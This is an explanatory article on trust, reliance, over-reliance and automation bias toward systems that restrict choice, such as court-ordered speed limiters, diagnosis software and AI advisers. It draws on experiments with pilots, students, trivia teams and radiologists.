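# Over-reliance on and attachment to automated systems that restrict choice

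## What it means for an automated system to restrict choice

An automated system restricts choice when it removes, blocks or hides options that a person would otherwise have had. A speed limiter restricts a driver's choice of speed, and medical software restricts a doctor's choice of diagnosis when it shows only five of several hundred possibilities. People still rely on such systems, sometimes too much, and some users speak of them with affection. "Trust", "reliance", "dependence" and "attachment" overlap in everyday use, so they need fixed definitions before evidence about any of them can be very useful.

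An intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system keeps a car from exceeding the speed limit. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (2026) describes a device that sits beside the steering wheel, finds the car's position by GPS and matches the car's speed to the local limit. When a driver at a demonstration in Arlington, Virginia, pressed the accelerator to the floor, an alarm sounded and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another, according to WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders*. Since July 1, 2026, Virginia judges have been able to order people convicted of reckless driving or excessive speeding to install an ISA system. The definition in the Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* concerns the speed at which the vehicle is *capable*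 of traveling, regardless of what the driver knows or wants.

### From informing to deciding

The same equipment can interfere much less with a driver's choice. At its mildest, it only displays the speed limit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) makes this display compulsory in every ISA system and lets the manufacturer add either a warning or a speed control function, which "attempts to limit" the car's speed. The warning may be a flashing symbol with a sound, or an accelerator pedal that vibrates or pushes back. Neither the display nor the warning restricts the driver's choice, since a driver who ignores them can still speed.

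A default comes close to restricting choice without doing so. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), drivers must be able to switch off intelligent speed assistance (ISA), but it comes back on every time they start the car. They can still choose any speed, though turning ISA off takes an extra action on each trip.

An automated system can restrict choice by shortening the list of options a person sees. Diagnosis software, for example, hides most of the possible answers and leaves the doctor a smaller option set. The doctor still makes the decision, but may never notice that another candidate existed. A speed limiter works differently, because drivers don't choose a speed from a list, and they know at once what they have lost when the car won't accelerate.

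A system that blocks an action may or may not allow an override, which is the power to act against the system in a single case. *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, describes a speed limiter with an override. The limiter cuts engine power at the legal limit, but the driver can restore it by pressing the accelerator further down. In the Arlington demonstration, pressing harder had no effect.

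The most restrictive systems make the decision themselves. An automated driving system, for example, chooses the car's speed. While it does, there is no human choice of speed for intelligent speed assistance (ISA) to correct, and the European Commission's rules let ISA switch off without telling the driver.

The literature on speed limiters often sorts them as advisory, voluntary and mandatory, but "mandatory" can mean that a system blocks speeding, that it does so without an override, or that someone has imposed it. Katteler (2005), in *Driver acceptance of mandatory intelligent speed adaptation*, reports on a trial in the Dutch city of Tilburg, where 120 drivers each spent six weeks with a car that restricted its own fuel supply above the limit. He calls the system mandatory, although drivers could overrule it with an emergency button. Vlassenroot, De Mol and colleagues (2009), in *Intelligent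 Speed Adaptation*, define a mandatory system as one that the driver cannot overrule, which would exclude the Tilburg cars. No law required the Tilburg drivers to have the device, whereas European law requires manufacturers to fit intelligent speed adaptation but forbids them to make speeding impossible.

### What the levels of automation leave out

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and manipulators, produced a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between people and machines. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of alternatives at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and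 at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the human. At level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also saw that a single number was too crude to describe how automated a system is. They split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A radar display, for instance, may gather and sort information with almost no human help but leave the choice of action entirely to the operator. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

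*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the same five roles. In ARC, the agent contacts an approver only when a specified risk requires approval, and an observer can only monitor.

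These scales measure how much of the work a machine does, which is different from how much it restricts choice. An airliner's autopilot does most of the flying, but the pilot can disconnect it with a button. A Virginia speed limiter does almost none of the driving. The person steers, brakes and picks any speed up to the limit, but can't choose to go faster. On the ten-level ladder, the limiter would sit near the bottom for most of the trip and at the top only for exceeding the limit. The four stages help to identify which choice the driver loses, but they don't show how much that loss matters to the driver.

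The ladder also includes only an operator and a machine, leaving out courts, employers and software companies. That suited its purpose of helping engineers design control systems for trained staff. The same assumption appears in the field's vocabulary. In a 1997 paper on how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley define use as the *voluntary* activation or disengagement of automation by a human operator, so a driver under a court order does not count as using the limiter.

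*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates who must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it. The distinction matters because a veto is much less useful to a person who learns of it after the system has taken an irreversible step.

### Who imposes the restriction, and who can get out of it

Classifying a restrictive system requires knowing who imposed the restriction, whether the person it affects can override individual decisions, and whether they can stop using the system altogether.

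The restriction may come from the person, an employer, a state or the system's provider. The source matters because a person can lose options without losing autonomy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which requires both values that are one's own and the freedom to act on them. Someone who installs software to block social media during working hours has fewer options but may be governing themselves well. Such a self-imposed limit is a commitment device. If an employer installs the same software, the worker loses the same options, but the limit is no longer an exercise of self-rule.

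Automated systems that restrict choice differ in how much they let users override them. The Washington State Legislature's (2025) bill on speed limiters requires the device to let the driver exceed the limit, but on no more than three occasions in each calendar month, so the driver has to decide whether an emergency justifies using one of them.

Systems also differ in how easily people can opt out, and opting out usually means giving something up. European drivers can switch off intelligent speed assistance (ISA) for one trip at a time, as often as they like. In Virginia, an order to use a speed limiter typically lasts six months, according to Land Line's *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks. What happens next?*. Under an Arizona bill covered in Land Line's *States turn to tech to slow down speed addicts* (2026), a judge could order a limiter instead of a license suspension. Drivers could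 refuse the limiter, but their license would then be suspended.

Quang Nguyen, a Republican state representative who supported the bill, objected to the idea that it was an intrusion. "This is about Big Brother already removing the privilege to drive," he told a hearing. He has a point, and it shows a weakness in defining restriction by the options a person *would otherwise have had*, since "otherwise" can mean different things. The limiter takes something away from a driver who could otherwise drive freely, but gives most of it back to one whose license would otherwise be suspended. Any judgment about a restrictive system needs to state which alternative it is being compared with, and people who feel grateful for a limiter may be comparing it with suspension.

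A system can also let people override it without letting them exit, or the reverse. In a Belgian trial in Ghent, Vlassenroot and colleagues fitted cars with a pedal that pushed back at the speed limit. Drivers could not switch it off inside the test area, but they could override it by pressing through the resistance. A ride-hailing driver is often in the opposite position, unable to change the fare for a trip but free to log off.

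The table places five examples. Apart from the limiter, the entries describe typical designs, and particular products differ.

| System | Effect on options | Who imposes it | Override | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered speed limiter (Virginia) | Blocks speeds above the limit | State | None in the Arlington demonstration | When the order ends |
| Ride-hailing app, for the driver | Offers one trip at a time and sets the fare | Provider, in a role close to an employer's | Driver may decline a trip but not alter its terms | Logging off, with loss of income |
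| Shortened list of diagnoses | Hides the less likely answers | Usually the hospital | Depends on whether the software accepts an answer from outside the list | Rarely the doctor's own decision |
| Website blocker | Blocks chosen sites for a set time | The person | None in strict modes | When the timer runs out |
| Chatbot whose provider withdraws a model | Removes one model from those on offer | Provider | None | Easy, but it does not bring the model back |

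The chatbot case differs from the others because the restriction is on users' access to the system, and the model they miss may never have restricted them at all. Their grief could be real without being evidence that people become attached to systems that control them.

### Trust, reliance, dependence and attachment

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. A driver may trust a speed limiter completely and still switch it off because she is late.

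A person relies on a system when they act on its output but could do otherwise. Reliance is a behaviour, so it does not require trust. For example, a driver who suspects that the car's map is out of date may still let the car control its speed because watching for signs is tiring. Reliance becomes over-reliance when the person's own judgment, or another source, would have done better.

Dependence means that a person functions worse, or goes back to old behaviour, when they lose the system. A courier who has learned a city only through an app's directions may be lost without the app and still dislike every hour spent using it.

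Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular object. People who are attached to an object seek it out, turn to it for comfort and feel distress at losing it. A driver who would be just as content with another maker's limiter values the function but is not attached to that particular device. Attachment does not require dependence, since a person may be fond of a chatbot and manage well without it.

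Other writers make these distinctions differently. Bengio and colleagues describe "emotional dependence" on chatbots as involving intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. This description may suit clinicians, but because it combines a bond with harm and loss of control, it makes it hard to ask whether people can form the bond without being harmed, or submit without forming the bond.

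Under the definition of reliance, a driver whose car cannot exceed the limit is not relying on the limiter, because she has no alternative. An observer cannot infer what she thinks of it from her steady 25 mph. Staying with a system is equally poor evidence of a person's attitude when leaving would mean losing a license or a week's income. The more a system restricts override and exit, the less an observer can infer from compliance about people's attitudes to it. Questionnaires only partly solve this problem. Drivers in the Tilburg trial became more favourable to their limiter with experience, but they were asked whether they were for or against it, and a person can favour a system without being fond of it.

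What looks like attachment to a restrictive system may not be attachment. The person may have accepted the system as reasonable, got used to it, or have no alternative. A Virginia driver who keeps the speed limiter in the car after the court order has expired would be better evidence of attachment than drivers who keep it while the order is in force, though even that driver might only be trying to avoid another ticket.

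## Trust, reliance and over-reliance

A pilot can disconnect an autopilot, so how pilots use it is some evidence of what they think of it. Most research on trust in machines comes from settings like this, where people are free to refuse. The concepts and measures from this research work well in those settings but need some revision before they apply to a system that people have to obey.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, tried to clarify the term "trust", which researchers had used to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the act of taking it. They adopted a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a doctor who has seen diagnosis software perform well may trust it and plan to use it on the next hard case, but not have time to type in the symptoms.

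In Lee and See's account, people base trust on what they know about a machine's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). Purpose matters most for restrictive systems. A driver under a court order may expect a speed limiter to work perfectly but think it serves the court's goals rather than her own. By Lee and See's definition she does not trust it, because trust is an expectation that the machine will help with one's own goals.

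### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Someone who has little trust in a poor system is therefore well calibrated.

Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper defines misuse of automation as relying on it too much, which includes failing to monitor it, and disuse as neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

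False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, who blame designers for overlooking how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of normal flights. In 1,000 flights, the crew will hear about ten false alarms and one true one, so even an alarm this accurate is wrong about ten times out of eleven. A crew that learns to ignore it will eventually miss a real fault.

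Trust that is calibrated on average can still be wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in a system's ability. Resolution is poor if the system's accuracy ranges from 50% to 95% depending on the case but the user's trust barely changes. They also add specificity. A driver with specific trust might rely on a speed limiter's map on motorways but doubt it on a street where the council changed the limit last week.

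Poorly calibrated trust in an AI can make people's judgments worse. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was telling the truth, with advice from an AI. When the AI was bad at the task and nobody told them so, they did worse than they would have done alone. Once the researchers disclosed how accurate the AI was, participants' accuracy recovered. A good AI helped with or without disclosure. At least part of the participants' overtrust came from expectations of AI they held before receiving any advice.

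### Why trust questionnaires predict behaviour poorly

The easiest way to study trust is to ask people about it, and their answers are somewhat related to what they do. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people's trust ratings correlated with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation at *r* = 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (*r*²). Even this modest link is unreliable, because the correlation was negative within each of three conditions the researchers compared, though in one it was too weak to be statistically significant.

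In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the literature on the correlation between trust and dependence (their term for the behaviour called reliance here) and found that it was quite low on average. People who trust automation more than others do not necessarily use it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. A company that improved its product and used a survey of trust to judge the effect would therefore overestimate the change in what its users do. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* concludes that falls in reported trust do not consistently change reliance.

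Part of the explanation is that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and the two can differ. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill all affect reliance without first changing trust. Convenience and embarrassment may do so too. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They rated the experts higher as sources of knowledge and the AI higher on social grounds. If they avoided the experts because asking felt awkward, trusting them more would not have led the students to ask. Because the study is qualitative, it can suggest a mechanism but can't show how common it is.

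Trust questionnaires are another part of the problem. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared trust scales and found that they measure two different things, so two studies of "trust" may not be about the same attitude. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people's use of generative AI, describes a three-item scale that responds to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicts people's intention to rely on it. But people don't always act on their intentions, and the review warns that a trust score alone, high or low, can't establish good judgment.

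People who score as more complacent on a questionnaire can even be better at catching automation failures. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a scale of general complacency about automation. In a condition where the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored as more complacent caught 53.4% of its failures, and the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular situation.

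### Measuring over-reliance

If a person gives the same answer as a system, an observer can't tell whether the system influenced her. Researchers therefore ask people to answer alone, show them the system's answer, and let them answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, 20 of which used a multi-step procedure like this.

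Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced a pair of measures for such data in 2023, and about half of the studies in the review use them. Both look only at cases where the advice could have made a difference:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice. A low share means under-reliance.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of right first answers that the person keeps against wrong advice. A low share means over-reliance.

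A hypothetical example shows why two numbers are needed. Ruth and Omar each judge whether 100 hotel reviews are genuine or fake. Working alone, each gets 70 right. The software also gets 70 right, but not the same 70. When the software's answer differs from theirs, Ruth usually switches to it and Omar usually keeps his own.

| First answer | Software's answer | Reviews | Ruth's final answer right | Omar's final answer right |
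|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 4 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 72 | 72 |

Ruth and Omar both finish with 72 right. Ruth corrects 18 of the 20 errors that the software could have fixed (90%) but keeps only 4 of the 20 right answers that it disputed (20%). Omar corrects 20% of the errors and keeps 90% of the right answers. Ruth over-relies on the software and Omar under-relies on it, but their accuracy, the most common measure in the review, is the same. Neither gains much from the software. Tossing a coin at each of the 40 disagreements would give 70 right on average, and always choosing correctly would give 90.

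Counting how often people switch to the software's answer would distinguish Ruth (34 switches in 40 disagreements) from Omar (6). But this measure is also incomplete, because it would not distinguish the coin-tosser from the perfect judge, who would both switch about 20 times.

The two measures leave out the ten reviews that Ruth and the software both got wrong. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts these as over-reliance because the final answer matches bad advice. That seems unfair to Ruth, who would have given the same answer without the software. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. If Ruth would otherwise have looked up the hotel, the software's agreement did harm that neither percentage measures.

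The procedure may also change what it measures. Designs that force people to think before they accept advice tend to reduce over-reliance, and having to commit to an answer first encourages such thinking. Outside a laboratory, people usually see the system's answer immediately, so they may defer to it more often than the experiments suggest.

### How often people rely too much or too little

There is no general rate of over-reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance in the traditional way and only 8 measured under-reliance. Over-reliance appears more often in this literature partly because researchers look for it more often. Almost all of the participants were lay people or crowd workers, often doing tasks unrelated to anything they knew, and seven studies used a simulated AI.

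*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports one of the stronger findings of over-reliance. In an interactive experiment with real incentives, merely knowing that advice came from an AI made people rely on it too much. Participants followed the advice even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment. This often led to worse outcomes for them and had unwanted effects on other people.

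The same researchers had outlined such a game a year earlier in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023). A player either keeps a sum of money or gives all of it to a partner they don't know, in which case the sum triples. The partner then keeps everything or returns half, so a player who gives 10 ends up with either 15 or nothing. In one round, the player receives advice based on the partner's past decisions, labelled as coming from an expert or from an AI. Because nobody can know in advance what the partner will do, the researchers planned to treat following counterintuitive advice as the sign of overtrust.

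That criterion is open to challenge, since advice that contradicts a hunch may be better than the hunch. The losses that Klingbeil and colleagues report partly answer this objection. A harder problem is that the effect of the label may not be robust. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), a student thesis, used a simplified version of the game in which advice came from ChatGPT in half of the trials and from another participant in the other half. Neither the source nor time pressure significantly affected how often people took the advice. A null result from a simplified game doesn't overturn the original finding, but it is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the label alone.

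The results are very different for experts working in their own field. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, competed alongside 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the agents' answers and 81.7% afterwards. Always picking the better of the two agents' answers would have given 77.6%, so the players improved on what the agents provided.

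The researchers found that teams missed 3.9% of their chances to get help from a right answer, and that the agents misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Both rates are low, though the rate of under-reliance is higher. The 1.7% figure makes over-reliance look rarer than the measure in the hotel example would, because it includes all the cases in which the team was right and the agents agreed with it. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time. Agreement could also lead to under-reliance, as when one agent repeated a team's own mistake and the team failed to take up the right answer 64.5% of the time.

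The tournament also tested delegation, which is closer to living with a system that makes decisions for people. On other questions, an agent could answer for the team without asking anyone, and a wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could prevent this only by muting the agent. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the agents on, and those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But the experts timed their muting poorly. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late, though these tended to be only a little late. The other 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a game of twenty.

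### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err", a tendency called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported a seemingly opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Schreck and colleagues describe the literature as conflicting.

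Differences in circumstances explain much of the conflict. In the 2015 finding, aversion follows an error that people have seen, whereas people with no experience of an algorithm can judge it only by its reputation. *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice* (Ortner and Velthuis, 2024) describes a single experiment in which both patterns developed. Participants played rock–paper–scissors with advice from an algorithm. They often relied on it too little, particularly if it had made early mistakes, but relied on it increasingly if its early predictions were correct. Rejecting advice also tended to make further rejection more likely. The same person could therefore appear averse or appreciative depending on luck in the first few rounds.

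Whether people rely on an algorithm also depends on what it is compared with. Schreck and colleagues cite work by Hou and Jung in which changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm produced opposite results. "An expert" is a stronger alternative to an algorithm than "another participant" is. Reliance also depends on the task, since people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective questions, and on whether people can adjust the algorithm's output.

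Algorithm aversion and appreciation are preferences between sources of advice, while over-reliance and under-reliance depend on whether the person or the algorithm turns out to be right. A preference alone therefore doesn't show whether people rely on algorithms too much. Omar might take an algorithm's advice twice as often as a friend's, which is appreciation, and still under-rely on it by ignoring most of the advice that would have helped him.

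### When refusal is impossible

All of these measures assume that the person makes the final decision. If the hotel software stopped advising Ruth and Omar and filed its own verdict regardless of what they thought, their wrong first answers would be corrected whenever the verdict was right, and their right first answers would be overturned whenever it was wrong. Both would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, the same as a user who always accepted the software's advice. Because the software would control the final answer, these scores would contain no information about Ruth or Omar.

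They are complying, which means acting as a system requires because they have no real alternative. People can comply with a system whether they trust it, despise it or have never thought about it. The line between compliance and reliance is a matter of degree, because refusing can be possible but have serious drawbacks. The Washington bill, for example, allows three overrides a month, so a driver who lets the limiter restrict her speed may be saving an override for an emergency. When software shortens a list of diagnoses, a doctor relies on it in choosing among those that remain, but only complies with the removal of the others if the software won't accept them.

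Another of Parasuraman and Riley's terms, automation *abuse*, fits some of these cases better than misuse does. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. If a hospital installs software that doctors can't overrule and the software makes a bad decision, saying that the doctors over-relied on it wrongly blames them.

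Over-reliance can still occur under a restrictive system, but only in the choices the system leaves open. A limiter that caps a car's speed at 45 mph lets the driver choose any lower speed. If she drives at 45 in thick fog because the car allows it, she is treating a legal maximum as advice about safety, when she could judge a safe speed better by looking at the road. This resembles what automation bias researchers call an omission error, which is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

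People have other choices after the system has acted. They can check a decision, contest it, appeal to someone with the power to change it, or leave. For example, a courier whose app calculates her pay can't refuse the calculation, but she can compare it with her own record of trips. If she never checks because she assumes the app is right, and a few minutes' work would have recovered a week's missing wages, she has over-relied on it in the full sense. If she finds the error but keeps quiet because she fears losing work, she has not relied on the app. If an appeal would cost more than the missing wages, it is sensible to let the matter go.

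The two measures from the hotel example could be adapted to study how people dispute automated decisions. The first would be the share of decisions that were wrong and worth disputing that a person disputed, and the second would be the share of right decisions that the person left alone. A worker who disputes everything would do well on the first and badly on the second. Researchers would have to know which decisions were wrong, whether the person knew of a way to object, and how difficult or risky objecting would have been. Few have tried this, and Raees and Papangelis list people's ability to contest or change what an AI gives them among the under-explored parts of the field.

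Staying with a system can also be over-reliance if leaving is easy. Someone who could switch to a better service in five minutes, but stays because he has never doubted his current one, is over-relying on it. The trivia teams were in a similar position. They could silence an agent before any question and still get its suggestions in the advice rounds, yet they mostly silenced agents late.

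## Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of finding and weighing information oneself, and it can lead to over-reliance. In a 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues treated it as a mental shortcut, in which people use an automated cue in place of careful looking and thinking. A pilot takes this shortcut if she shuts down an engine after a fire warning without checking its temperature gauge, even if the engine really is on fire. Most of the time, the shortcut causes no problems.

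Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point to it, as when a pilot overlooks a burning engine because no warning sounded.

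Complacency is reduced monitoring, in which an operator checks the raw readings less often than she should. It can go on for months before anything fails. Automation bias concerns the decisions she makes. The two overlap in omission errors, since an operator who has stopped watching the gauges will miss any problem that doesn't trigger the alarm. But an operator who isn't complacent can still make a commission error, by checking the gauge, seeing a normal reading and obeying the alarm anyway.

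Trust can encourage both complacency and automation bias, though neither requires it.

### The engine fire

The best-known evidence for automation bias comes from a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared two electronic checklists with a paper one. The first electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, while the second detected completed items and marked them off itself. Twelve crews from a major airline flew a routine trip of four short flights.

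*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) examined how crews used these checklists when dealing with an engine shutdown. According to later accounts of the simulation, 75% of crews with the self-completing checklist wrongly shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with the paper checklist.

Those percentages are much less reliable than they sound. If they come from the same twelve crews, divided among three checklists, each group had about four crews, and three crews made the mistake in one group compared with one in the other. Suppose the checklist made no difference and four of those eight crews would have made the mistake anyway. Randomly dividing the eight into two groups of four would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, almost half the time (34 of the 70 possible divisions).

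Automation may not have been the whole cause in the simulation. Mosier and colleagues concluded that asking crews to carry out the steps from memory also discouraged them from gathering information. A routine that pilots have memorized may have much the same effect as one built into the software.

### Larger experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, describes experiments with many more participants and a proper comparison group. In the first, 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Over just more than an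 hour, the aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6.

Although the correct information was on the screen throughout, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, and almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

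The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with about 84 for students without it. Students with the aid gained roughly eleven correct responses on the events it handled properly and lost roughly six on the others. Whether the overall gain is worthwhile depends on which events they were. If the six include an engine fire and the eleven are routine radio calls, the aid has made the flight more dangerous despite raising the score.

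Professional pilots also make these errors. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. When the pilots later described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This is a problem for accident investigators who ask an operator whether she checked, because she may sincerely believe that she did.

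Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. Pooling results, they estimated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, compared with having no software. If clinicians working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong if the software gave wrong advice on all 100. The relative increase was much larger among Skitka's students, whose error rate rose from 3% to 41%, but they had an easy task that they almost never failed unaided. Clinicians make many mistakes without help, so the same number of extra errors produces a smaller ratio. Goddard and colleagues also note that most studies find better performance with decision support overall, and that these studies often overlook the new errors it introduces.

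### Why people defer

People may defer to automated systems to save effort, since checking takes work and rarely changes anything if the system is usually right. If so, they should defer more when disagreeing takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested this in an experiment with 2,784 participants, who reviewed an AI's annotations of ten tables of emissions data. Some of them had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. This group engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. The researchers could attribute the difference to the extra work because they had assigned it at random.

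Skitka's results fit this explanation less well. Students who had the aid found the task as difficult as those who didn't, reported trying as hard, and did no better with the joystick. If the aid saved them effort, they didn't notice it or use that effort elsewhere.

Automation bias may come from trusting a system too much. If so, people who think highly of a system should defer to it more, and people who see it fail should start checking it. The first prediction holds up fairly well. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants with more negative attitudes to AI and automation corrected the AI more often, though they also changed more annotations that had been right. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on effort because researchers cannot assign attitudes at random. Over half of the participants also skipped the attitude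 survey, and they behaved much like the participants with the most positive attitudes to AI.

The second prediction failed. The researchers varied the AI's accuracy on the first three tables, and this made no difference to how people treated the other seven. Ortner and Velthuis, by contrast, found that early mistakes made people less willing to take an algorithm's advice in rock-paper-scissors. Feedback may explain the difference, because a player who takes bad advice immediately sees that they have lost the round, while an annotator who lets an error through may never find out.

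The students in Skitka's experiment didn't overrate their aid, either. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Overestimating its reliability can't be the main reason they did so, though a general readiness to go along with machines might be.

**Divided attention.** People with several things to watch may not look at the evidence that contradicts the system. If so, the bias should shrink when that evidence is as prominent as the system's output, and Skitka's last three studies support this. Participants read about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant in which a computer and the ordinary gauges disagreed, and were told how reliable each was. With both sources in plain view, they showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that participants in the flight task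 had not looked at the gauges, rather than that they had looked and trusted the computer more.

Later experiments showed that this conclusion was too simple. Some people looked at the evidence and still made errors, either because they dismissed it or because they didn't take it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* calls the second problem "looking-but-not-seeing." Participants opened enough information to tell that the automation was wrong, but still made the error. Making evidence visible will therefore help only some people.

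The car and power plant studies also found a different bias. When one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, people tended to act if acting carried little risk or if inaction might be disastrous, whether the recommendation to act came from the computer or the gauges. Automated aids mostly recommend actions, so some apparent commission errors may be ordinary caution, such as shutting down a reactor because a rather unreliable computer reports overheating.

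**Shifted responsibility.** People may feel that they are no longer responsible for watching for trouble once a system does it. In Skitka's first experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (*r* = 0.44) and more commission errors (*r* = 0.66). But they answered the question after the flight, and following the aid for an hour may well have led them to feel that it was responsible.

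Reminding people of their responsibility has mixed effects. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect on how well they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots might do both anyway. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites another flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or for accuracy reduced automation bias.

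Effort has the best causal evidence of the four, from a large randomised comparison. It may also explain some of the others. People stop looking at a gauge partly because looking takes effort, and they can comfortably justify stopping by telling themselves that the aid is responsible for the gauge.

### Doctors with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identifies a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

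| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

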